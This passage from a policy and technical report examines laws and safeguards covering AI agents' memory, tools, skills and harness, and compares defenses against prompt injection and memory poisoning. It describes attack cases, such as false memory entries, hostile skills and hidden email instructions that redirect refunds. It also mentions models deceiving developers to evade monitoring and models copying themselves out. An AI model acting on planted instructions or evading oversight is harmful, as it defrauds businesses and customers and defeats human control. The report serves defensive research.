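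### Which incidents developers must report

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Incident | Harm required | Could an altered agent qualify if its weights are intact? |
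|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, in a disaster |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Perhaps, since the law doesn't define loss of control |
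| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it deceives the developer, not just a deployer |

Even for weights, the reporting duty is narrow. A developer would not have to report that a foreign state had copied its frontier model if nobody was hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, one of several changes meant to address opposition to the bill.

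The catastrophic-risk category covers a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The crimes include theft, so an altered agent that stole more than $1 billion could qualify. If a criminal directs a hijacked agent step by step, however, the developer can argue that the agent had meaningful human oversight. That argument is weaker if a poisoned memory entry causes the theft weeks after the attacker planted it.

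Smaller losses would take a long time to add up to a catastrophe. The 20,000 altered agents in the earlier example would need almost seven years to cause $1 billion in losses. The definition also requires a "single incident", and it is unclear whether losses at thousands of separate businesses would count as one.

Loss of control has a much lower threshold, because one injury is enough. If a false memory entry leads a hospital's agent to order a harmful dose of a drug, the hospital has lost control of the agent in an ordinary sense. But people who work on AI safety usually use the phrase to mean that a model has escaped human direction, and this agent followed the record it was given. A regulator could reasonably choose either reading.

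### The exclusion for other software

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute". Every agent combines a model with other software, but the exclusion does not apply when the model materially contributed to the harm.

If malware hidden in a harness package empties bank accounts without using the model, the exclusion applies because the model contributed nothing. If a false memory entry instead leads the model to order the same transfers, the model makes each harmful call, which looks like a material contribution. The developer could reply that the false entry was the real cause and that any competent model would have done the same. The law doesn't specify how to weigh those causes.

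The exclusion also applies only to catastrophic risk. A developer therefore couldn't use it to avoid reporting a loss of control that injured someone.

The larger obstacle is that only the developer has to report, and its deadline starts when it discovers the incident. The hospital can report what happened, as any member of the public can, but if it says nothing, the developer may never learn that anyone changed the agent's memory.

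### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident and the same exclusion as California's law, almost word for word. The Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) likewise lists the security of unreleased weights as a topic for a large developer's framework and doesn't mention memory, tools or skills.

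New York's deadline is shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The deadline doesn't help if the developer never learns of the incident.

The penalties section also allows a large developer to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). If someone has altered an agent, the developer will probably blame the attacker or the business that let the attacker in. The act gives victims no new right to sue.

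New York could widen its rules without passing another law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office that runs the program may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, ask developers for more information after an incident, including how the agent was set up. The office has opened registration for large developers, and the state attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November.

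Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Earlier drafts that reached further

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered much more of an agent. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) defined the bill's term "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, such as retraining the model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept this definition. It also counted a copy of a model combined with other software as a "derivative", so most agents built on a covered model would have been derivatives.

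AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against unsafe post-training modifications and explain how its tests assessed the risks of such changes. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing critical harm and to make sure that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative.

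Even so, SB 1047 would have missed most of the alterations described in earlier sections. Its cybersecurity duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so it would have excluded the kitchenware shop's agent. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million or something comparably grave. Its definition of a modification also concerned changes to capabilities. A false entry stating that a customer has already received a refund changes the information the agent acts on, but hardly changes what it can do. An edited prompt that removed a safeguard against misbehavior would have fit the definition more clearly.

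SB 1047 was stricter about model weights than the present law, SB 53. Theft of weights would have counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the much narrower SB 53 followed a year later.

New York's law went through a similar change. An early version, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could cause danger if someone misused it, modified it or combined it with other software. The current requirements don't include this. The first version also had a broader list of safety incidents. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that list included unauthorized access to weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Legislators therefore had wording available that covered more than the weights.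 But the same revisions cut many other duties, so the changes don't show that anyone judged the risk from altered agents to be small.

### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The weights are therefore part of the model, while the memory store, tools, skills and harness are mostly part of the system. The rules that apply to a model depend largely on how capable it is, and those that apply to a system depend largely on what people use it for.

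Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which is much more detailed.

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that it applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But the same paragraph directs signatories to consider the foreseeable system around the model, including other software that people may connect to it, when they assess the model's risks. The glossary also treats one model with access to different tools as different versions of the model, so under the code a developer can create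 a new version without changing the weights.

This approach affects several of the code's measures:

- **Testing.** Signatories must test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those it is likely to have in use. They must also match what relevant misusers could achieve with it.
- **Disclosure.** They must give the EU's AI Office the system prompt. If asked, they must also describe how the model fits into AI systems, as far as they know.
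- **Monitoring.** A company that runs its own agents on its model must monitor the model as part of those agents.
- **Updates.** Signatories must revise their safety report if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools and changed integrations are among the examples. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish reassessing it before release.

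These are the most detailed provisions on harnesses in the laws and codes discussed here. They should produce better estimates of what a model can do in practice. *HarnessRisk* found that the harness can greatly change how often attacks on a model succeed, so a developer that tested only a bare model could badly misjudge its behavior.

But the provisions don't require anyone to protect a particular harness from tampering. They also concern only systemic risks, which would not normally include routine refund fraud. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people.

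### The code's security commitment

The code's security commitment is mainly about weights. Its stated purpose is to keep the risks from unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft acceptable. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to list every place they store a model's parameters, encrypt the stored copies, limit access to them and check the backgrounds of staff who have it. Developers must plan for outside attackers, including a group that closely matches the crime syndicates at RAND's third level.

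Some measures also protect integrity. Developers must check training data for signs of tampering and isolate models so they can't copy themselves out or sabotage work. The list doesn't include memory stores, tool descriptions or skills.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. The commitment also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. Both rules make sense for secrecy but make less sense for integrity, since a hospital that uses an exempt model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with it.

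The exemption will also cover more models if open ones keep improving. If open models soon reach the frontier, as the chief executive of Hugging Face has predicted, nearly every commercial model could be less capable than at least one of them. The code would then not commit developers to securing most of the models that businesses use, even though those models would still have access to customers' accounts and files.

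### One incident under two sets of rules

The code's reporting rules are broader than California's. Signatories must report serious incidents that their model led to "directly or indirectly", and a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to four invented events, each involving a frontier model whose developer has signed the code and knows what happened.

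| Event | Report required in California? | Report expected under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A false memory entry leads a hospital's agent to order a fatal dose | Only if this is loss of control | Yes, within 10 days |
| A hostile skill leads unsupervised agents to steal $2 billion in one incident | Yes, if the model materially contributed | Yes, within 15 days at most |
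| A false memory entry costs a shop $240 | No | No |

In the hospital case, the EU report would be more useful to anyone studying altered agents because it must eventually include a root cause analysis, covering the inputs that contributed to the model's output. A developer that investigated properly would therefore look for the false entry, but it would need the hospital's help because the entry is in the hospital's memory store. The code asks signatories to tell users and other businesses how to report incidents, which makes such help more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

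### System duties in December 2026

The AI Act's main rules for AI systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The duties for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, don't apply until 2028.

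Other rules do apply. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and extended the act's list of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The two new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says they cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that offers an agent to the public must also generally make clear that people are dealing with an AI. None of these rules requires anyone to protect an agent's memory or tools.

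The EU AI Act's postponed rules will come closest to protecting deployed agent behavior. Article 15 will require providers to make high-risk systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This rule would cover an agent that screens job applicants, whose performance an attacker could alter with a false memory entry or a hostile tool description. The provider would have to guard against both, although the act doesn't mention either by name.

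These rules would probably still not cover the kitchenware shop's agent after December 2027, because handling refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules also focus on harm to people's health, safety and rights, so a business that mainly risks losing its own money has to rely on its own precautions.

### Company frameworks and official advice

The largest developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In New York, failing to do so will be a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to review every change to its coding agent's permissions, California could penalize it for breaking that promise, though the maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

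This could discourage companies from promising much. A developer may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The required framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not have to address ordinary fraud committed through a customer's agent.

Parts of the companies' policies cover more than the weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied to new agentic systems that substantially advanced capabilities and to significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model. Anthropic's 2025 policy paired security for the weights with safeguards against misuse of the deployed model. Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels, which concern weights. All three policies governed what the developer did with its own models and products, and none could be used to oversee a memory store that a customer's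 agent fills after deployment.

Governments have also started to advise businesses about agents. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI that recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. In the same month, the US standards agency NIST asked the public for information on securing agents. Such advice deals with the deployer's decisions more directly than SB 53 does, but a deployer can ignore it without breaking any AI law. A judge might still treat widely accepted advice as evidence of what a careful business would have done.

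### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

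The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill for uniform national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model documentation, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

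Approval before release works for dangers that come from training, but it works less well for an agent that changes every week. An evaluator could test the model in the developer's own harness, but couldn't test a skill that a stranger will publish next month or a memory that the agent hasn't saved yet.

The SAFE AI Act could reach further into deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Because liability would depend on what happened, it could apply when an altered agent injures someone. Much would depend on whether a developer could defend itself by showing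 that someone else had changed the agent.

The White House has moved faster than Congress on outside audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors could examine harnesses as well as models if instructed to.

### Coverage of each part

The table shows what these rules require for each part of an agent. "Specific" means a rule names the part or plainly describes it.

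| Part | Specific binding duty in December 2026 | Who has the duty, and when | Voluntary or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SB 53: follow a published security plan, and report access, changes or theft that cause injury. AI Act: adequate cybersecurity | Large frontier developers for the plan, all frontier developers for reports, and providers of models with systemic risk under the AI Act | RAISE Act from January 2027; the EU code's detailed security measures |
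| Memory store | None | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| Tool registry | None | Nobody | EU code: developers test with realistic tools and reassess if new tools undermine the safety case |
| Skill library | None | Nobody | EU code, only as part of how a model fits into a system |
| Harness | None | Nobody | EU code: developers test with realistic scaffolding, disclose the system prompt and monitor their own agents |

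Two kinds of rule apply to every row. Developers may have to report serious harm regardless of which part of the system caused it, and the EU's high-risk rules will cover whole systems from December 2027. The fifth premise of the argument for wider protection is that present duties mostly don't cover changes outside the weights. This is therefore correct for duties to prevent tampering, but less accurate for duties to report its results.

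A deployer can still have legal duties where the table lists "None". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to protect it from unauthorized alteration. If the kitchenware shop served European customers, a false entry about one customer's refund could put the shop in breach. A false entry about a supplier's reimbursement policy could cost the shop far more, but the regulation would not cover it because the policy isn't personal data.

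## Technical protection for the mutable layers

Deployers can protect much of the mutable part of an agent with methods already used to secure model weights. An inventory, digital signatures, restricted write access, two-person approval and a log of changes work about as well on a skill or a refund limit as on a weights file. They work less well on memory, and none of them shows whether an authorized change was a good idea.

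### What carries over from weight security

A weights file stays the same between releases, so a deployer can approve one checksum and treat any other value as an alarm. The same check works on tool descriptions, skills, system prompts and permission settings, which also stay the same between updates. A memory store may change every minute, and its checksum changes with each new entry, whether that entry is true, mistaken or hostile.

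A deployer can't fix a memory store's contents in advance, but it can fix the record of how they came about. Let *eₜ* be the latest write or deletion and *H* a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly forge. The log then keeps a running value:

Lₜ = H(Lₜ₋₁, eₜ)

If someone edits an old record, the recomputed values stop matching from that point on. The deployer has to keep copies of *L* where an attacker can't reach them, or the attacker could recompute the whole chain.

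Two-person approval also needs adjusting for agent memory. Two managers can review a change to the refund limit, but not four hundred memory entries a day. They can instead approve the rules for which entries the agent may save and what those entries may influence.

### Inventories, signatures and pins

An inventory lists everything that shapes the agent: the model version, the harness and its software packages, the system prompt, each tool description, each skill and any outside page it loads, the permission settings and the rules for memory. For each item, the deployer records a fingerprint, an owner and the date of approval. Hashing all the fingerprints together gives one value for the whole list. When that value changes, comparing the old and new lists shows which item changed. This catches unannounced changes, such as a vendor's overnight update to a system prompt. Many deployers would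 have to build this inventory from scratch. *The Model Context Problem*, an article on tool servers, suggests that most organizations don't know which tools their agents have.

The publisher signs an item by hashing the file and signing the hash with a private key. The harness checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. This blocks files from impostors and files altered on their way to the deployer, but not files signed by a thief who has the publisher's key. The LiteLLM attackers published with the company's credentials, and their versions might have carried valid signatures too if the company's build system had signed releases automatically.

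Pinning guards against changes made after approval. The deployer saves the fingerprint of the version it reviewed, and the harness refuses any other version until someone approves it, even if the genuine publisher signed it. For a tool, the harness hashes the name, input schema and description each time it connects. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly.

A pin covers only what the deployer hashed. AIR's demonstration skill would have passed the hash check because its hostile instructions were on an outside page. To prevent this, the shop would have to copy the page into the skill and pin both, or stop skills from loading instructions at run time. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the shop can pin its description but not the code that runs when the tool is called.

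### A source for every memory entry

Recording where a memory came from prevents an agent from later treating a customer's claim as fact. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IBM researchers, proposes a separate software layer between agents and their memory stores. When an agent tries to save something, the layer records which user, agent, session or policy it came from and compares it with existing entries. It can then add the entry, merge it, let it replace an older one, quarantine it or reject it. The researchers have built part of this design, but their preliminary evaluation measured how reliably agents completed tasks, not how well they withstood attacks.

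Once an entry has a source label, the harness can either show the label to the model or enforce a rule based on it. The best-known figure for showing the label is a drop in one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* reported the figure in August 2026 and called the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The figure comes from the abstract of a conference talk by Shub Argha, an engineer at Arcade.dev. Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* describes a system in which a server adds a notice that another agent wrote the stored text and that the text may be out of date.

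The abstract doesn't define contamination or give the model or the number of trials. The test may have been very small, since the two percentages would fit eight and three cases out of nine if Argha rounded the first one down. Even if the percentages are accurate, a third of cases were still contaminated despite the warning. Argha's design therefore also records who wrote each entry and when, and stores fingerprints of the files the entry describes, so that the harness can flag the entry as stale when those files change.

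A small open-source project tested enforcement instead (*Experiment Results*, 2026). All 12 delayed poisoning attempts succeeded without protection. Fingerprint checks stopped nine of them, and checking the source of each field stopped the other three. But according to the project's summary, *Trust-Chain Trifecta* (2026), the tests involved no language model and didn't cover persuasion. The results show that the checking software follows its rules, but they provide little evidence about what happens when someone persuades an agent to save a falsehood.

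Signatures on memory entries also don't protect against persuasion. Promptfoo, which catalogs attacks on AI systems, recommends checking each entry's signature at retrieval and discarding unsigned entries. This stops an intruder who writes directly to the memory files, but if a customer persuades the agent to save a false statement, the shop's own memory software will sign it. The label has to keep showing that a customer made the claim, and the harness has to prevent payments from being decided by such claims.

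Sometimes the safest choice is to save nothing. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of FENCE, a privacy tool, with 15 people. FENCE lets an assistant use sensitive information in the current conversation but keeps categories the user has chosen out of its memory. A shop could apply the same rule to anything a customer claims about its refund policy.

### Separating data from instructions

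Taint tracking is a way for the harness to keep data and instructions apart. Each piece of text gets a label ℓ, which is 1 if it comes from a trusted source and 0 if it doesn't. Anything the agent produces from inputs x₁ to xₙ gets the lowest label among them:

ℓ(y) = min(ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ))

The harness then allows a sensitive action, such as a payment, only if its label is 1. On its own, this rule would stop most agents from taking any sensitive action after reading a single email, because everything afterward would be labeled 0. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces the problem by selectively hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. CaMeL, another 2025 design, has one model write the plan from the user's request alone, while a second model with no tools extracts details from untrusted text.

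Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark pairs ordinary requests with hostile instructions in more than 900 combinations and uses programs to check the results, such as whether money moved. FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely "with a modest loss in utility".

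AgentDojo's standard attacks never change, so defenses that have learned to recognize them look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another model to revise each attack for up to six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. It tested ten defenses on five models. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model. The last two columns show how many tasks the agent completed with no attack, on three of AgentDojo's domains and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks.

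| Defense | How it works | Revised attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 28.0% | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those the task needs | 7.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a model checking for conflicts | 6.4% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
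| ROPE | Traces where sensitive inputs came from | 4.4% | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | Keeps untrusted text away from the plan | 0.0% | 26.3% | No result |

PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but revised attacks got past it because hostile text doesn't have to look like an instruction when the user has asked the agent to act on whatever it finds. Without a defense, the standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content determine the action, and in 43.3% where the request specified everything. The first group had only 24 cases. On this model, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate to about 10% or less in both groups.

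How much usefulness an agent loses with Progent depends on the test. *Progent* (2025) reported that the defense cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing usefulness. Ma and colleagues found only a small loss on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn the agent could do almost nothing. ROPE has the best balance of security and usefulness in the table, though some of the same researchers built it. A deployer would need to try each defense on its own tasks, since neither benchmark has tasks like those of a kitchenware shop.

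### Permissions enforced outside the model

Removing unneeded tools is the simplest limit on an agent, but it stops only some attacks. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built a system that shows an agent only the tools for its type of task and checks each call. It blocked every attempt to run shell commands in a 500-task trial. On AgentDojo, attack success fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%, probably because many of those attacks misuse a tool the job requires, for example by sending money to a criminal with the same tool the agent needs to pay the landlord.

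The check therefore has to cover what the agent does with the tool. AgentCap, from Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call and states its purpose.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks whether the rules allow that tool for that purpose and whether the agent has completed any required earlier step, such as looking up a balance.
3. The engine checks whether the call would give the agent a forbidden combination of powers, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.
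4. For sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, it checks that the value appears in a trusted source. A recipient that appears only in an untrusted document fails.
5. If everything passes, the engine issues a signed permit. In the banking example, the permit covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.
6. A gateway checks the permit against the actual call before passing it to the tool.

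The third step addresses the problem Kaptein and colleagues identified, in which each action is allowed but the sequence leaks data. Each refusal also lowers an agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8, by 30%. By default, an agent loses permission to make changes after two refusals in a row and all its permissions after three.

Across 949 attacks on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the drawbacks are refused work and the effort of writing the policy.

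The zero result calls for some caution because Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions, though they froze the policies before testing. They also ran each condition only once, and they list adaptive attackers and persistent memory as future work. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used inputs that the policy had failed to protect. Others targeted only the agent's messages to the user, which a check on tool calls can't detect.

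*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assigns planning, approval, execution and auditing to four separate components. Each approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that the approver saw, so nobody can swap in a different command before execution. In 313 test cases, attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 valid refunds a month would have to process 111 of them by hand.

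Other designs reportedly have smaller losses in task completion. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which enforces fixed rules that neither users nor agents can override. In its developers' own tests, SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while an earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer. Progent's results in its developers' tests looked just as good until other researchers tried it on harder tasks.

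All these gates fail if the agent can bypass them. NVIDIA recommends keeping the password or key where the agent can't read it and having the enforcing software attach it only to approved calls. It also advises using warning signs, such as an unusual pattern of calls, only to reduce an agent's authority. If good behavior could increase that authority, an attacker could gain extra access by having the agent behave well for a while.

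### Rolling back derived entries

Restoring a whole memory store from a snapshot is simple, but it discards every good entry added since the snapshot was taken. A clean snapshot may also no longer exist. If the shop keeps snapshots for 30 days and finds a false entry that is six weeks old, every snapshot it has will contain that entry.

Source records allow a more selective repair. Each summary, skill or merged entry has to record which items went into it. When the shop finds a false entry, it can then:

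1. Stop new writes and save a copy of the current state as evidence.
2. Find everything that draws on the false entry, then everything that draws on those items, and so on.
3. Delete items that have no other source.
4. Rebuild the rest from their remaining sources, oldest first.
5. List the payments and messages that the agent made while any of this material was in its context.

In the earlier example of the supplier's supposed reimbursements, the shop would first rebuild the weekly summary, then the refund skill that drew on it. The last step creates work for people, because restoring a snapshot does not reverse a payment.

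Deciding what counts as a source is hard. If the harness lists only the entries the agent mentions, it will miss some that influenced the result. If it lists everything in the context, nearly every later item may soon count as a descendant, and the selective repair becomes a full reset. Listing too much is the safer error when the agent handles money.

Current products offer limited support for any of this. In a pilot, Ding and colleagues found that memory software doesn't expose some governance information of the kind such a repair needs. They also classify rollback as a new attack surface. A thief who could trigger a rollback might erase a fraud warning or restore a skill with a known flaw, so a rollback needs the same approval and logging as any other change.

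### Proof of the running configuration

An inventory lists what should be running. If someone has replaced the harness, the replacement could still report the approved fingerprints. Attestation solves this problem by having hardware that the harness doesn't control provide cryptographic proof of what is running.

When the shop's server starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs. That software then does the same for the prompt, tool list, skills and permission settings it loads. Before the payment service releases any credentials, it sends the chip a random number, which stops an attacker from replaying an earlier answer. The chip signs that number together with the combined fingerprint, using a key that never leaves the chip. The payment service then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved list.

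The shop can include the latest log value, *Lₜ*, to show which memory history the agent is using. It can't measure a hosted model's weights this way because they run on the developer's computers, so the shop would need a signed statement from the developer. The attack tests described above evaluated permissions and source checks, not attestation, so the case for attesting a whole agent rests on how the method works for other software. Attestation proves only which configuration is running, so a badly written prompt can still pass.

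### Better models as an alternative

These protections would matter less if models reliably resisted manipulation, and some have improved greatly. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's models, a single attack on an agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about two months later. In browser tests without extra safeguards, the rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or 1 case in 148. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card (its published account of a model's safety tests), reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding work succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario.

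These large gains weaken any argument based on attack rates from older models. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of only 0.3% for standard attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Adding CaMeL would have cut the model's task completion rate from 70.2% to 40.4% while adding very little safety.

But resistance to prompt injection has improved unevenly. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, yet on coding and computer-use tests it scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview. Deployers who upgrade can therefore lose some resistance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found low failure rates for direct attacks but higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they usually reach agents.

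General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks either. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks succeeded in an average of 90.55% of runs when agents decided one step at a time, and 79.05% when they planned first. The more capable of the four models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's. The four models, which included GPT-5, are no longer the latest. The difference between them and Anthropic's recent models suggests that resistance depends on training aimed at it, and a shop choosing a cheaper model can't assume the model has had that training.

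A low success rate per attempt can also add up, since an attacker can send 200 messages in an afternoon. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the formula given earlier for poisoned memory entries applies. At 0.43% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.9957²⁰⁰, or about 58%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the results for Opus 4.6 contradict this. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts. VentureBeat reported a rate of 78.6% after 200, and 57.1% with safeguards on. Evidently, attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others. In the extreme case, attacks would always succeed in the same 0.43% of situations and never in the rest, so repeated attempts would not raise the success rate. The true figure for a model like Mythos Preview should lie between 0.43% and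 58%, unless attackers learn from their failures and do better than the formula predicts.

A gate outside the model reduces the risk over the whole range. If it blocks nine in ten of the harmful actions that get past the model, and its misses are unrelated to the model's, the rate per attempt falls to 0.043% and the 58% falls to about 8%.

A model cannot be expected to resist some alterations. A false entry saying that the shop has already refunded a customer contains no instruction and looks like thousands of true entries. A raised refund limit takes effect after the model has finished. A well-behaved model should normally follow a bad policy that a manager has signed.

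### The refund agent with these measures in place

AgentDojo assumes the user is honest and only outside content is hostile. But the user of the kitchenware shop's agent is a customer, who may be the attacker. A rule that trusts whatever appears in the user's request would let a thief send the refund to any card. The shop has to trust only its order records and signed policies, and treat everything a customer writes as an unverified claim.

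| Event | What the measures do |
|---|---|
| A customer gets the agent to save that suppliers reimburse every damaged order | The source label keeps the entry from influencing payments |
| A stranger changes the store-credit tool's description | The pin fails, and the harness drops the tool until someone reviews it |
| One employee raises the refund limit to $5,000 | The change has no effect without a second approval |
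| Hidden text in an email asks for a refund to a different card | The payment service pays only the card on the order |
| The agent proposes $2,400 for an order with one broken cup | The payment service holds any refund above the damaged item's price |
| A customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken grinder | Nothing stops it, and the agent pays $180 |
| The harness vendor signs an update that makes the agent less cautious | The pin delays it, but a reviewer who sees only a valid signature will let it in |
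| Two managers approve a 90-day refund period after misreading a 30-day policy | Every check passes |

The measures have drawbacks here too. A customer whose card has expired will need a person's help to get a refund, and a supervisor will have to review some honest claims in which several items broke. The shop could relax either rule, but an attacker could then imitate the cases it exempts.

In the last row, the 90-day policy is a mistake, but the inventory lists it, its signature is valid, attestation proves that the agent is using it, and the agent follows it correctly. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the policy with what the shop intended or notice that refunds have risen. Until then, only a limit on total refunds can contain the loss. If the shop normally refunds $900 a day and its payment service stops at $1,500, the mistake can cost at most about $600 a day, or $18,000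 if nobody notices for a month.

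## Who should answer for a change, and when it should be reassessed

Only the kitchenware shop could tell that its 90-day refund policy was a mistake. But other people write most of the software, tools and skills its agent uses, and can change them without asking the shop. Ideally, each duty would fall on someone who can both see a change and prevent it, but for most agents, nobody can do that for every part.

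| Who | What they can change | Why they can't answer for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights and, for a hosted model, which version runs | It doesn't know its customers' policies and usually can't see their memory stores |
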